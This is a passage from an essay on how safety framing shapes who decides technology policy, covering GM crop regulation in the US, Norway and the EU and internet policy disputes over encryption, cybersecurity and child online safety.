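But because the policy treated the technique as nothing special, no official had to decide whether the country should use it, and nobody got a hearing on that question. Congress didn't have to vote either, since the policy needed no new law. The policy took effect at once, and the White House asked the public for advice mainly on refinements such as the definitions of "pathogen" and "new organism".

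Economics did influence the design of the rules. A White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1986) predicted that biotechnology would become "a major industrial force". A gain to the whole economy could therefore help shape the rules, but they offered no obvious way to consider a loss to one farmer.

### Comparing a new food with a familiar one

Regulators still needed a way to judge foods that nobody had eaten before. Toxicologists usually test a chemical by feeding animals far more of it than a person would swallow, but a rat can't eat a hundred times the normal amount of potato. In 1993 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, recommended a method based on *substantial equivalence*. The developer compares the new food with its familiar counterpart, and if the two are substantially equivalent, regulators can treat the new food like the familiar one. If they differ, for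 example because the new food contains an extra protein, the developer tests whether the difference is safe.

Judging crops only on health and environmental evidence can work well. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make better animal feed. Tests with blood from people allergic to the nuts showed that the new protein was a major allergen, and Pioneer dropped the project.

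Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer attacked the concept of substantial equivalence in *Nature* in 1999. They argued that nobody had defined how much difference was too much, so calling two foods equivalent was a commercial and political judgment presented as science. International food standards later described the comparison as only the starting point of a safety assessment. But even a perfect comparison would cover only what is in the food, so it would miss other differences, such as whether a farmer needs a license to replant the seed.

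The FDA used similar reasoning about labels. In 1992 it decided that GM foods as a class did not differ from other foods in any important way and needed no special label. A group that included scientists and clergy sued, and some of them said they needed labels to follow their religious beliefs. A federal judge ruled against them in 2000, holding that the FDA could consider what consumers wanted to know only if the food differed from other foods in some material way.

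Vermont passed its own labeling law in 2014. Within weeks of the law taking effect in 2016, Congress pre-empted it with a national disclosure rule, to be run by the Agriculture Department's marketing service. Shoppers got some of the information they wanted, sometimes only as a code to scan, but it came through marketing officials because the safety agency had no grounds to require it.

### Alfalfa and the neighbors' seed

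A GM alfalfa shows how the American system treats a farmer's economic loss. Farmers grow alfalfa mostly for hay. Monsanto and a partner, Forage Genetics, altered it to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, and three agencies then looked at it:

1. The FDA reviewed the companies' comparison of the plant's composition with that of ordinary alfalfa, in a voluntary consultation, and had no further questions.
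2. The Environmental Protection Agency decided how farmers could use glyphosate on the crop and how much could remain in the hay.
3. The Department of Agriculture had to decide whether the alfalfa was a "plant pest", meaning roughly something that injures or infects plants. It had authority because the developers had used a bacterium that causes plant disease to insert the gene.

Bees can carry alfalfa pollen for miles, so growers of conventional and organic seed feared that the new gene would spread to their crops and that organic dairies and foreign buyers would then reject those crops. Most of the 663 public comments opposed approval, but the department approved the plant in 2005. The seed growers sued, and in 2007 a federal judge stopped new planting until the department had properly studied the environmental effects, including the effect on farmers who wanted to grow alfalfa without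 the gene.

The Supreme Court lifted the planting ban in 2010, though it agreed that the growers could sue because of the costs of testing and protecting their seed. In its study, the department considered a compromise that would have kept GM alfalfa away from seed-growing areas, but in January 2011 it approved the crop without restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the approval in 2013, ruling that the department had no power to keep regulating the alfalfa once it had found that the crop wasn't a plant pest. The court said that cross-pollinating a neighbor's field was not the kind of harm that made a plant a pest.

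The growers had delayed most planting for nearly four years, and a government study had described their losses in detail, but no agency had the power to act on those losses. The law on environmental review had broadened the issues under consideration but had given agencies no new grounds for a decision.

### Norway's additional tests

Norway tried to widen the grounds for decisions beyond health and environmental evidence. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Gene Technology Act* (1993), people must produce and use GM organisms in an "ethically justifiable and socially acceptable manner", in line with sustainable development and without harm to health or the environment. Officials considering a release must also give weight to whether it benefits society. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board's *Sustainability, benefit to the community and ethics* describes these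 extra tests as the main difference from other countries' laws.

The board advises the government on applications. Casper Linnestad, an official at the environment ministry, said it was not a traditional expert committee, since its members should ideally reflect society at large. It could therefore ask whether Norwegians had any use for a herbicide-tolerant maize and how it would affect farmers in the country that grew it.

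The extra tests seem to have decided few cases, if any, by themselves. Linnestad counted only four GM plants that Norway had actively approved, some carnations and a tobacco, but gave health and the environment as the main arguments for the country's bans. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board recommended many rejections. *Competing knowledge claims and GMO assessment by the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board* found that the special clauses gave the authorities more room to refuse, but doubted that they would use it. The board (2019) also attributed the small number of approvals partly to how few applications had met the Act's requirements. The law may also have discouraged some companies from applying, an effect that a count of decisions would not show.

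So officials may have one lawful reason available and still prefer another. Norway belongs to the European single market and follows much of its law, so a health argument was probably easier to defend to trading partners than one about social benefit. However, in 2023 a Norwegian government committee that disagreed about much else unanimously wanted to keep the extra tests in a revised form.

### What people wanted to know

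For *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (PABE), Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) held 55 focus groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain to find out which issues ordinary people would want discussed. They also studied how officials, companies and campaigners imagined the public. Many of those professionals thought that people opposed GM food because they didn't understand genetics or wanted a world without risk. CORDIS's *EU study uncovers myths about public attitudes to biotechnology* reports that the study dismissed such views of the public as "mere myths".

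The participants knew little about genetics, but they asked why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and who would be responsible if something unforeseen went wrong. They accepted that life involves risk, and they expected surprises, partly because of mad cow disease. They objected to officials who said there was nothing to worry about.

Their last question doesn't fit neatly under either safety or ethics. Someone who thinks experts can't foresee every harm has a good reason to ask whether the benefit is worth the risk. *Biotechnology and the European public* reports a similar pattern in a large survey from November 1999. People who saw moral difficulties or no real benefit were generally unwilling to accept the risks they perceived, while medical uses remained popular. PABE's focus groups were too small to show how many people held each view. Wynne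 had also argued something similar about experts and the public for years, so it would be surprising if his project had found the opposite.

In the summer of 2003, an independent board ran a government-funded, nationwide debate in Britain called "GM Nation?", with about 675 public meetings and nearly 37,000 completed questionnaires. More than half of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. About 85 percent thought the crops would mainly benefit producers and not ordinary people, and more than nine in ten thought profit was driving the technology.

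People who spend a summer evening at a meeting about GM food probably have strong views about it already, so the organizers had also recruited 77 other people, in ten groups, who met twice with two weeks in between to read and think. These people began with milder views. As they learned more, they grew more doubtful about GM crops in general, but also readier to see possible benefits in medicine and for poor countries. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues surveyed a representative sample after the debate and found about 36 percent opposed to GM food, 13 percent in favor and 39 percent neither. Public hostility was therefore real but much weaker than the meetings had suggested, and supporters were a small minority in the survey too.

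In March 2004 the government announced that it saw no scientific case for a complete ban. It opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape that researchers had tested in British fields, because wildlife had done worse there, and it approved one GM maize with conditions because wildlife had done better. Its decisions closely followed the field trials. European law would not have let it refuse a crop because 85 percent of respondents thought that the wrong people would profit. (Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up on it a few weeks later and blamed the conditions.)

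### What the trade panel accepted

By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had taken the European Union to the World Trade Organization. Europe had stopped approving GM crops in the late 1990s, after several governments said they would block approvals until there were new rules on labeling and tracing. American maize growers said they were losing about $300 million a year in sales. Six European countries had also banned particular crops the EU had approved.

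The panel of three trade experts issued a report of more than a thousand pages in September 2006. It applied an agreement under which countries may protect health, animals and plants if they base their measures on science. Its reasoning on delays was fairly generous to a careful regulator:

- A regulator may take the time it reasonably needs to check an application.
- New evidence that contradicted what scientists had believed, and that affected all GM products, might even justify suspending all approvals for a while.
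- Waiting for better laws, or pointing in general terms to the need for caution, did not justify years of delay.

To ban a crop, a country needed a risk assessment that supported the ban. That assessment could rely on the views of a respectable minority of scientists. If there was too little evidence for any assessment, the country could ban the crop provisionally while it looked for more. The six countries met neither condition, because the EU's own scientific committees had already had enough evidence to assess the crops and had found them safe.

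European law allowed countries to ban an approved crop only on safety grounds, so they defended their bans as safety measures. The panel therefore didn't have to judge an openly social or ethical ban. An appeal to public morals would have raised different questions under other trade rules. The panel also didn't decide whether GM food was safe, or whether Europe could require prior approval.

Poland tried something similar in the EU's court in 2009, when it defended its ban on GM seed partly as an expression of Christian ethics. The judges found that Poland had not shown that ethics was the law's real purpose, so they never ruled on whether ethics could have justified the ban. Vermont's legislators had the opposite difficulty, because they had a safety motive and needed to prove a different one.

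### A right to refuse

In 2015 the EU changed the law so that a government could use a two-stage procedure to stop a GM crop being grown on its territory without claiming that the crop was dangerous.

1. While the EU is considering a crop, a government can ask the company to leave its territory out of the approval. It needs no reason, and if the company doesn't object within 30 days, the exclusion goes ahead.
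2. If the company objects, or if the EU has already approved the crop, the government can pass its own restriction. It then needs a reason, such as land use, town planning, farm policy, social and economic effects, or keeping GM material out of other products. The reason can't conflict with the EU's assessment of environmental risk, and the restriction must be proportionate.

A temporary rule let governments use the first stage for crops already approved or under consideration, and 19 of the 28 member states did. Seventeen asked to exclude all their territory, Belgium excluded Wallonia, and the United Kingdom excluded Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

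France banned MON810, an insect-resistant maize from Monsanto, in 2008 and again in 2012. Each time, its highest administrative court struck down the ban because the government hadn't established a serious enough risk. In 2015, after the change, France asked for an exclusion and got it without having to prove anything. The country, the crop and the company were the same, but the government no longer needed a safety reason. This is good evidence that the limit on grounds for a ban had been keeping other objections out, and that Monsanto's influence doesn't fully explain why the earlier bans failed.

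This evidence is imperfect because Monsanto had largely given up on selling GM seed in most of Europe by then and lost little by agreeing to the requests. Since companies accepted all the requests, governments never had to defend the reasons on the second-stage list, and nobody knows whether courts would accept those reasons.

The change did let elected politicians state their reasons more plainly. Richard Lochhead, the Scottish minister responsible, said that GM crops could damage the country's "clean and green brand" and with it the food and drink industry. Scientific organizations protested, and they could reasonably argue that he was wrong about the brand. But he didn't have to present a worry about reputation as one about health, so voters who disagreed with him knew what his reason was.

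### What refusing costs

Trade agreements demand evidence because a government may otherwise refuse a crop to protect its own producers from foreign competition. If governments can also cite "social and economic effects", they could easily use that reason to justify protectionism. A ban on growing a crop is fairly unlikely to be protectionist, since it stops domestic farmers from using the seed but still lets in harvests from their foreign competitors. Europe, for example, imports huge amounts of GM soy for animal feed. The risk of protectionism is greater when governments can restrict imports. In 2015 the European Commission proposed letting governments restrict GM food and feed as well, but the European Parliament overwhelmingly rejected the idea, partly for fear of breaking up the single market.

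The more serious harm is to farmers who would have gained from the crops. In 2014, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and found that GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, while cutting pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in developing countries.

India and Bangladesh both considered an eggplant engineered to resist a caterpillar that farmers otherwise spray against constantly. India's expert committee approved it in 2009, but the environment minister held public hearings in seven cities and then stopped it in 2010, citing public opposition, state governments' doubts and gaps in the testing. Bangladesh approved it in 2013. In a later randomized trial there, farmers who grew it got about 50% higher yields and spent much less on pesticides. Indian farmers who might have benefited had no more say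 in the refusal than alfalfa seed growers had in the American approval.

These figures weaken the case for refusing a particular crop, but they don't show that yields should be the only consideration. Even when farmers gain on average, some people can lose, including neighbors who can no longer sell their harvest as GM-free. Voters can remove a minister who has to weigh these gains and losses, but a plant-pest regulator isn't allowed to consider them.

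### Gene-edited plants from 2026

Breeders can now edit a plant's own DNA, or add DNA from a plant it could have crossed with, without bringing in genes from an unrelated species. The EU calls these methods *new genomic techniques*. Its highest court ruled in 2018 that the GM laws covered plants made with newer editing methods. Parliament and the member states changed that on June 17, 2026. According to the European Commission, the new rules entered into force on July 16 and will apply from July 17, 2028. The old rules cover these plants until then.

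The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories. A plant belongs in category 1 if nature or ordinary breeding could also have produced it, which lawmakers defined with numerical limits. For example, an edited plant may have up to 20 changes for each basic set of chromosomes, and an edit may insert or replace up to 20 letters of DNA but delete any number. Category 1 plants are exempt from the GM laws, while the rest fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment and authorization. Ancsy's *Szakmai szervezetek jogi fellépést sürgetnek az új uniós génkezelési technikákkal szemben* (2026) reports that, according to Hungarian campaign groups, 94 percent of eligible plants could fall into category 1.

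Putting a plant in category 1 is officially a technical matter that "does not involve any risk assessment or risk management considerations", but it also determines whether a country can refuse the plant. Governments lose their 2015 right of refusal for category 1 plants and keep it for category 2, because growing GM plants is "an issue with strong national, regional and local dimensions". A government that objected to GM crops because of who owned the seed would have the same objection to many edited plants, yet whether it can act on that objection now depends on a count of DNA letters. Substantial equivalence once helped regulators decide how to test a food. The European version also removes governments' right to refuse some crops for reasons unrelated to testing.

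The lawmakers did not apply the idea of equivalence consistently. They kept herbicide-tolerant plants out of category 1, although they noted that such plants can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying whatever the breeding method. They also barred category 1 plants from organic farming pending further consideration of whether gene editing fits organic principles, which is a cultural question about what organic farming is. So they could act on reasons other than equivalence when enough of them wanted to.

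Labels were harder to agree on. Sellers must label bags of category 1 seed, and the plants go into a public database, but food made from them needs no label. Laboratories often can't distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one, as the regulation notes, which makes a labelling rule hard to enforce. Organic labels have the same difficulty, though, and rely on paperwork from farm to shop. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from the Austrian GM-free food industry, complains that consumers lose their choice and that organic and GM-free producers face large obstacles.

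The patent dispute was mainly about breeders. Under Europe's traditional plant variety rights, a breeder can cross a competitor's variety with another and sell the result. But if the competitor's variety carries a patented trait, the breeder may need a license to sell anything that inherits it. In February 2024 the European Parliament voted to ban patents on all plants made with the new techniques, according to Wolff's *EU regulation on plants from new genomic techniques*. The member states wouldn't accept a ban, and the final text relies on voluntary commitments, according to the campaign group Inf'OGM. García Vidal and Amils Arnal conclude in *NGT plant patenting* (2026) that the text makes no substantial change to patent law.

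A company seeking category 1 status must disclose the patents it knows about, but those patents can't affect whether the plant qualifies. The European Commission must oversee a voluntary code on fair licensing. A year after the first products reach the market, it must also study seed prices, farmers' rights to save seed, the risk of lawsuits over accidental pollination and the power of large seed companies. If it finds serious problems, it must propose new laws where appropriate. Few safety laws include this much on who gains and who loses. But the study will come after the plants are on sale, when breeders and farmers may already depend on them.

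A decent argument for this order is that a patent doesn't change what is in a plant, that ownership affects all of agriculture, and that patent reform deserves its own law. Thirty European farm and food organizations welcomed the regulation, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), and it could bring farmers disease-resistant crops years sooner. Its supporters mostly got what they wanted in 2026, but the Parliament's demand on patents has to wait for a study and then a proposal, which may never be made.

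Six governments, including those of Austria, Hungary and Slovakia, had said they would vote against the text, and three planned to abstain, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council of Ministers expected to ratify text on new genomic techniques*. Slovakia has since asked the EU's Court of Justice to review the regulation, and a German organic breeding association and others have brought a separate case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* summarizes the arguments in the second case. It lists the claim that lawmakers got the science of equivalence wrong first, ahead of arguments about patents, labels and the loss of national cultivation bans.

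## Internet policy from 1993: encryption, cybersecurity and child protection

Opponents of GM crops could read the studies they were arguing about, but in the dispute over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, American officials said for years that the best evidence was secret and that outsiders therefore couldn't judge the policy. Campaigns to protect children online have given authority to very different people, such as parents, because anyone can understand a father's account of what his daughter saw on her phone without access to secret information.

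### A telephone chip with a spare key

On April 16, 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Strong encryption was about to become cheap, and the FBI feared that its wiretaps would soon pick up nothing but noise. The chip was meant to give callers privacy while leaving the police a way in, an arrangement called *key escrow*:

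1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and its own secret key. The government split a copy of that key in two and stored the halves with two different agencies.
2. When two people made a call, their telephones agreed on a temporary key for that call. Each chip also sent out a short block of data containing the temporary key, locked with the chip's own key.
3. Police with legal authority to listen could read the chip's serial number from the block, collect both halves of its key, unlock the temporary key and decrypt the call.

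The government classified the encryption method, partly because anyone who knew it could build a compatible telephone that left out the block for the police. Buyers therefore had to trust that the method was strong. The White House (1993) offered to let independent cryptographers examine it. Five did, and reported that summer that they had found no shortcut for breaking it, but they couldn't publish the details others would have needed to check this finding.

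An outside researcher, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories, then found a flaw in another part of the escrow system while testing a computer card that used it. A receiving chip checked the block for the police with a code that had only 65,536 possible values, so Blaze could have a computer try random blocks until one passed, which usually took less than an hour. A criminal could do the same to use the government's strong encryption without giving the police access.

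Government agencies made the decisions about Clipper. The White House said the National Security Council, the Justice Department and the Commerce Department were among those that had proposed it. In February 1994 the White House set up a working group that included the FBI and the NSA. Officials said the group would "work with industry and public-interest groups", though neither had a seat. That month the government also adopted Clipper as a standard for its own use, although nearly all the public comments had been hostile.

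In public, the administration stressed that Clipper was voluntary, and the White House told critics that the standard "in no way prevents the public from using other encryption technology". But the FBI had concluded in 1993 that Clipper could succeed only if the alternatives were outlawed, according to documents that a privacy group obtained in 1995. MIT's course page *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)* describes these documents. The FBI's conclusion was probably the most important fact in the debate, and publishing it would not have helped any criminal escape a wiretap. The digital-rights group EFF dates the end of the proposal to 1996, after strong public opposition and Blaze's discovery.

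### What the cleared members found

Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, had defended this kind of secrecy in 1982, the year of the National Academy panel that Gieryn studied. Inman wrote that the reasons for protecting information were often more sensitive than the information itself, so public review of those reasons was not "feasible or workable". Critics of encryption policy kept hearing a shorter version of this argument, "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us."

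In November 1993 Congress ordered a study that could test this claim. The study was to cover how encryption affected business and privacy as well as national security and law enforcement, so its agenda was wider than safety. The National Research Council published the resulting report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, in 1996. The sixteen members of its committee included a former deputy director of the NSA, a former attorney general, executives from banking and computing, and Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of modern cryptography. The law required the defense agencies to cooperate, and the thirteen members with security clearances heard the secret briefings.

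The cleared members agreed that the public could debate the policy reasonably without the secrets. An official dealing with a particular country might need to know what its spies were doing, for example, but a citizen needed to know only that some countries would always be unfriendly. The committee couldn't rule out that an agency had held something back, but noted that the agencies had every reason to present their best case and that members who had worked with them for years heard nothing inconsistent with their experience.

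All sixteen members backed the report, which concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* quotes their view that government secrecy about private-sector security and public consensus were "largely incompatible". They still took the police's concerns seriously and accepted that criminals would also benefit from encryption.

Secrecy explains the exclusion of outsiders here better than the safety frame does. The committee discussed the same dangers as the agencies had, but once a few trusted outsiders had seen the files, officials could no longer use those files to dismiss everyone else.

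Despite the advice, the government kept promoting forms of key escrow for several years. It did not substantially relax its export controls on encryption until 2000, after software companies had complained for years about losing sales to foreign competitors. Privacy campaigners wanted much the same change, but the companies' money and jobs probably had more influence than the campaigners' arguments.

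### How computer security became national security

Nissenbaum (2005), in *Where Computer Security Meets National Security*, distinguished two ideas of security. Computer scientists mostly wanted to protect computer users from attacks on their machines and data. National security agencies worried about threats to the country, and companies that owned music and films wanted to include illegal copying among the dangers.

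Spying and protecting users can conflict. The NSA knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for its own spying. An engineer who only wanted to protect users would have told Microsoft at once. The tool the NSA had built to exploit the flaw leaked, and in May 2017 criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England.

In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) applied the theory of securitization to networks. They described "cyber security" as computer security plus securitization, and identified three features of how people talk about it. Officials describe chains of disasters in which a failed network brings down banks, power stations and armies. They connect these disasters with ordinary experiences such as credit card fraud, which make the larger threat easier to believe.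 They present the subject as so technical that only experts can handle it, which Hansen and Nissenbaum call *technification*.

Technification, or treating an issue as a technical matter for experts, helps to explain who gains authority. When people see a danger as enormous, they don't want amateurs in charge of it, and when they see the solution as technical, there seems to be nothing political to discuss. A citizen who asks how much surveillance is acceptable can then seem to have misunderstood the subject. Computer scientists gain a public role, security agencies gain a new field, and private companies gain influence because they own most of the networks.

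Hansen and Nissenbaum's main example is Estonia, where the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the center of Tallinn in the spring of 2007. Many of the country's ethnic Russians protested, and the police arrested 1,300 people. Attackers then flooded the websites of the parliament, ministries, newspapers and the two largest banks with traffic until the sites stopped working. Estonian officials spoke of terrorism and a threat to national security. Hansen and Nissenbaum found that the government's account in the international press was largely about who had sent the traffic and how to stop it, and never included the Russian minority's possible grievances.

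The dispute over the memorial was plainly a cultural question, and it disappeared from that coverage. But foreign newspapers might have neglected an Estonian monument anyway, and the study doesn't show that Estonians stopped arguing about it. The allies were only partly persuaded. NATO did not treat the attacks as military action, although it later backed a cyber defense center in Tallinn.

In 2008, a commission at a Washington think tank urged the next US president to declare that the country would protect cyberspace with "all instruments of national power". The Internet Governance Project's *Cyber security for people or nations* (2009) called this approach fundamentally misguided, because most trouble on the internet was ordinary crime and vandalism. The commission's fears have looked less exaggerated since December 2015, when hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in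 Ukraine. But people can agree that a danger is real and still disagree about whether soldiers, police or engineers should deal with it.

Alarm doesn't have to lead to secrecy. In 1991, the National Research Council's computing board gave one of the earliest warnings, writing that a future terrorist might do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. The same board organized the 1996 study that called for an open debate.

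### A police group in Brussels

The encryption dispute returned once messaging services such as WhatsApp adopted *end-to-end encryption*, which prevents even the company from reading its users' messages. Even if a judge approves a search of those messages, the police may get nothing. In June 2023 the European Union set up a group to study this and other obstacles to police work.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision setting up a high-level group on access to data* (2023) promised an "inclusive" forum, including privacy experts and non-governmental organizations, but the group's members were national governments, the Commission and EU bodies. Those bodies included the EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies, which had relevant expertise, as well as its police agency, Europol. The EU's data protection supervisor could attend only as an observer and had no part in writing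 the recommendations. Anyone else could attend only the particular discussions they were invited to.

Several digital-rights groups offered their help in October 2023. The organizers turned them down and suggested they send written comments. The groups then learned that companies had been invited. In January 2024, twenty-one organizations complained in an open letter, ARTICLE 19's *Call to the High Level Group on Access to Data* (2024). They also objected that the High Level Group had published no minutes and did not appear in the EU's register of expert groups.

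Three months later, the European Commission (2024) replied that it had valued the views of civil society at a public consultation that February. It said the group didn't belong in the register because it was mainly an inclusive forum, not an adviser to the Commission. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 decision, under which the group was to recommend changes to EU policy and law.

EDRi, which signed the letter, gave a much less flattering account of the consultation. In its *High-Level Group “Going Dark” outcome*, campaigners complained of misleading instructions about what they could discuss, and said they had talked with a Commission official instead of the High-Level Group's members. EDRi opposed the High-Level Group's aims, so its account may be one-sided. But the German MEP Patrick Breyer (2024), in *Transparency of High-Level Expert Group on access to data*, also pointed out that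 the group had replaced its original rules with less transparent ones that January.

The group made 42 recommendations, including one that technology companies design their products to give police lawful access. Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), found the group's report well argued, but "strictly from a law enforcement perspective", which is unsurprising given the group's membership. Governments may reasonably ask their police what they need, and the recommendations couldn't become law without the usual legislative process. But the criticism is stronger because the Commission had described the group as a place for everyone to find "commonly accepted solutions".

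The next group was more open. The European Commission's *Informal Commission Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption* provides for a public call for applicants, up to fifteen members with expertise that includes cybersecurity and fundamental rights, a full seat for the data protection supervisor, and published minutes. The group's task is to find technical ways for police to read encrypted data "without undermining cybersecurity". Many cryptographers think this is impossible. Members who agree may say so, but nobody has asked them whether police should have such access.

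### A decency law without hearings

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 was Congress's first big attempt to protect children online. The act made it a crime to send "indecent" material to anyone under 18 over the internet, or to display "patently offensive" material where a minor could see it. The penalty was up to two years in prison. The act's sponsor, Senator James Exon, had shown colleagues a binder of pornographic pictures printed from the internet. Congress passed the act very quickly and held no hearings on the provisions that became law.

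People who would have been useful witnesses at congressional hearings went to court instead. The American Civil Liberties Union sued alongside groups including an AIDS information service and an organization against prison rape, both of which had to discuss sex frankly to do their work. Librarians and internet companies brought a second suit. Judges in Philadelphia watched a demonstration of how the web worked and heard from experts on filtering software, so the trial supplied much of the evidence that Congress hadn't gathered.

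In June 1997, in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the Supreme Court struck down the central provisions of the Communications Decency Act. Justice Stevens accepted that protecting children was an important aim, but found that the law suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to. Under it, he wrote, a parent who e-mailed information about birth control to a 17-year-old at college could go to prison. Stevens also noted the lack of hearings on the provisions.

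Haste explains more here than the safety frame does. The judges considered the same danger to children, but they took longer and heard from more people. Unlike the farmers who objected to GM alfalfa, the challengers also had a constitutional ground that could defeat a safety law. Teenagers were still mostly absent from the case, although it concerned what they could read.

### Research that prosecutors rejected

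Ten years later, many parents feared that strangers were using MySpace, then the most popular social network, to find children. The attorneys general of 49 states pressed the company to check its users' ages. In January 2008 they and MySpace agreed to create the Internet Safety Technical Task Force to look for technical solutions, and researchers at Harvard's Berkman Center ran it.

The task force's members came from internet and telephone companies, child-safety organizations, civil-liberties groups and firms that sold age and identity checks. The age-check firms therefore took part in discussions about whether websites should buy their products. No young people were members, but academic advisers who had interviewed and surveyed young people reviewed the existing research for the task force.

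The review found that the usual picture of the danger was largely wrong. Children were more likely to be bullied, mostly by other young people, than to meet a predator. Adults who committed sex crimes against minors they had met online seldom pretended to be children, and their victims were usually teenagers who knew they were dealing with an adult. The young people most at risk online often had serious problems at home or elsewhere offline, so an age check would do little for them. The task force's final report found no single technology that would solve the problem and did not recommend mandatory age checks.

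Several attorneys general were angry. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who had helped lead the campaign, answered that predators were approaching children online every day, whatever the academic statistics showed. Tom Corbett of Pennsylvania cited the 183 people his office had arrested. Nancy Willard, an internet-safety writer, reviewed his announcements of those arrests and found that most had come from stings in which officers posed as children. Such arrests show that some adults are looking for children, but they provide little evidence of how often children are harmed. The officials' complaint that some of the research was old was stronger, since social networks were growing very fast.

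In many of the earlier cases, treating a question as one of safety gave authority to people who could measure a danger. The attorneys general, however, drew their authority from voters and from the victims they had met, and they felt free to reject the expert advice they had asked for. Officials may be more likely to reject such advice on child protection than on other kinds of safety, because an official who calls a danger to children rare can seem indifferent to the children it harms.

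### Bereaved parents and a new regulator

Britain took much longer to pass its law. The government published its plans in 2019, a committee of both houses of Parliament examined a draft in 2021, and the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. It covers illegal material as well as legal material that could harm children, such as encouragement to self-harm.

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in November 2017. In the last six months of her life she had saved, liked or shared about 2,100 Instagram posts connected with depression, self-harm or suicide. A coroner decided in 2022 that such material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Her father, Ian Russell, and other bereaved parents became some of the most effective campaigners for the law.

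Like the Cumbrian sheep farmers, these parents knew from experience things that regulators had missed. Molly's family had spent years trying to get her data from technology companies, and other families had never managed to find out what their children had seen. This time ministers listened, and the parents won a change to the bill that lets the regulator obtain such information for a coroner investigating a child's death.

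The Act made Ofcom, which already regulated broadcasting and telephones, the regulator of a large part of the internet. Ofcom can:

- write codes of practice that tell companies how to meet their duties, subject to Parliament's approval;
- demand information from companies about how their services work;
- fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater;
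- ask a court to cut off payments to a service or block access to it in serious cases;
- require a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages.

Elected politicians settled the broad aims and left most of the detail to a specialist body, Ofcom. Ofcom said it had heard from about 27,000 children and 13,000 parents while preparing its rules for protecting children, which is far more participation than any nuclear reactor licensing board had. The children could affect the details but couldn't reopen Parliament's decision that pornography sites must check ages.

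Free-speech campaigners also had some success. In 2022 the government dropped the original bill's requirement that large services address some legal material that might harm adults. Security researchers had less success, although nearly 70 of them warned in 2023 that no technology could scan encrypted messages without weakening everyone's privacy. A minister told Parliament that Ofcom would order scanning only when it was technically feasible, but the power to order it stayed in the Act.

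Strict age checks for pornography began in July 2025. Visits to the largest sites fell, but downloads of software that hides a user's location rose sharply, so it isn't clear how many people stopped watching and how many got around the checks. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, and the government refused. Some small hobby forums closed because their volunteers felt unable to take on the paperwork or the legal risk, while the companies that check ages gained a large market. Parliament had debated the burden on small sites, but treated it as a side effect of a safety law.

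### Australia sets an age

Since December 10, 2025, large social media services in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account. Services that don't can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Parents can't exempt their children, and the law doesn't punish children or parents who get around it.

The government introduced the bill on November 21, 2024, and Parliament passed it about a week later. A Senate committee gave the public roughly a day to comment and held one short hearing. It received about 15,000 submissions, many more than anyone could have considered properly in that time.

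Much of the expert advice opposed the ban. In October 2024, more than 140 academics and organizations called a ban "too blunt an instrument" in an open letter. The Australian Human Rights Commission had serious reservations, and mental-health charities worried about young people who look for help online. Minus18, a charity for young LGBTQ people, surveyed nearly a thousand of them, and almost all said social media was important for reaching friends and support. A gay teenager in a small town who knows no other gay people can lose a lot when their account closes, even if the average teenager is better off.

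Supporters of the ban were more vocal. Bereaved parents campaigned for it, as did News Corp's newspapers, which were also in a dispute with Meta, Facebook's owner, about payment for news. In polls, about three-quarters of Australians favored it. Supporters could also argue that waiting for conclusive evidence would leave a generation of children in an experiment run by companies that profit from their attention.

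Treating the question as one of safety can't explain the short consultation, because another parliamentary committee had just spent about six months studying social media and its harms. That committee heard from many more witnesses, didn't recommend a ban, and asked the government to work with young people to design rules for them. Its report came out three days before the bill. An election was due within months, and both main parties wanted credit for acting.

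Only some of the neglected questions came back once the rush was over, which suggests that haste was not the only obstacle. The government had a year to prepare, and the online safety regulator consulted companies, experts and young people about how the rule should work. Ministers also reversed a promised exemption for YouTube. But whether to have the rule at all was no longer open, so a decision made in a week limited what could be discussed for much longer. In November 2025 two 15-year-olds asked the High Court to overturn the law because it limited their freedom of political communication, and in court someone had to answer their argument.

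Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he wanted children off their devices and "onto the footy fields". That is an openly cultural reason, about what a good childhood looks like. In this case the safety argument was made alongside the cultural one and helped adults turn their idea of childhood into law, while children had little say.

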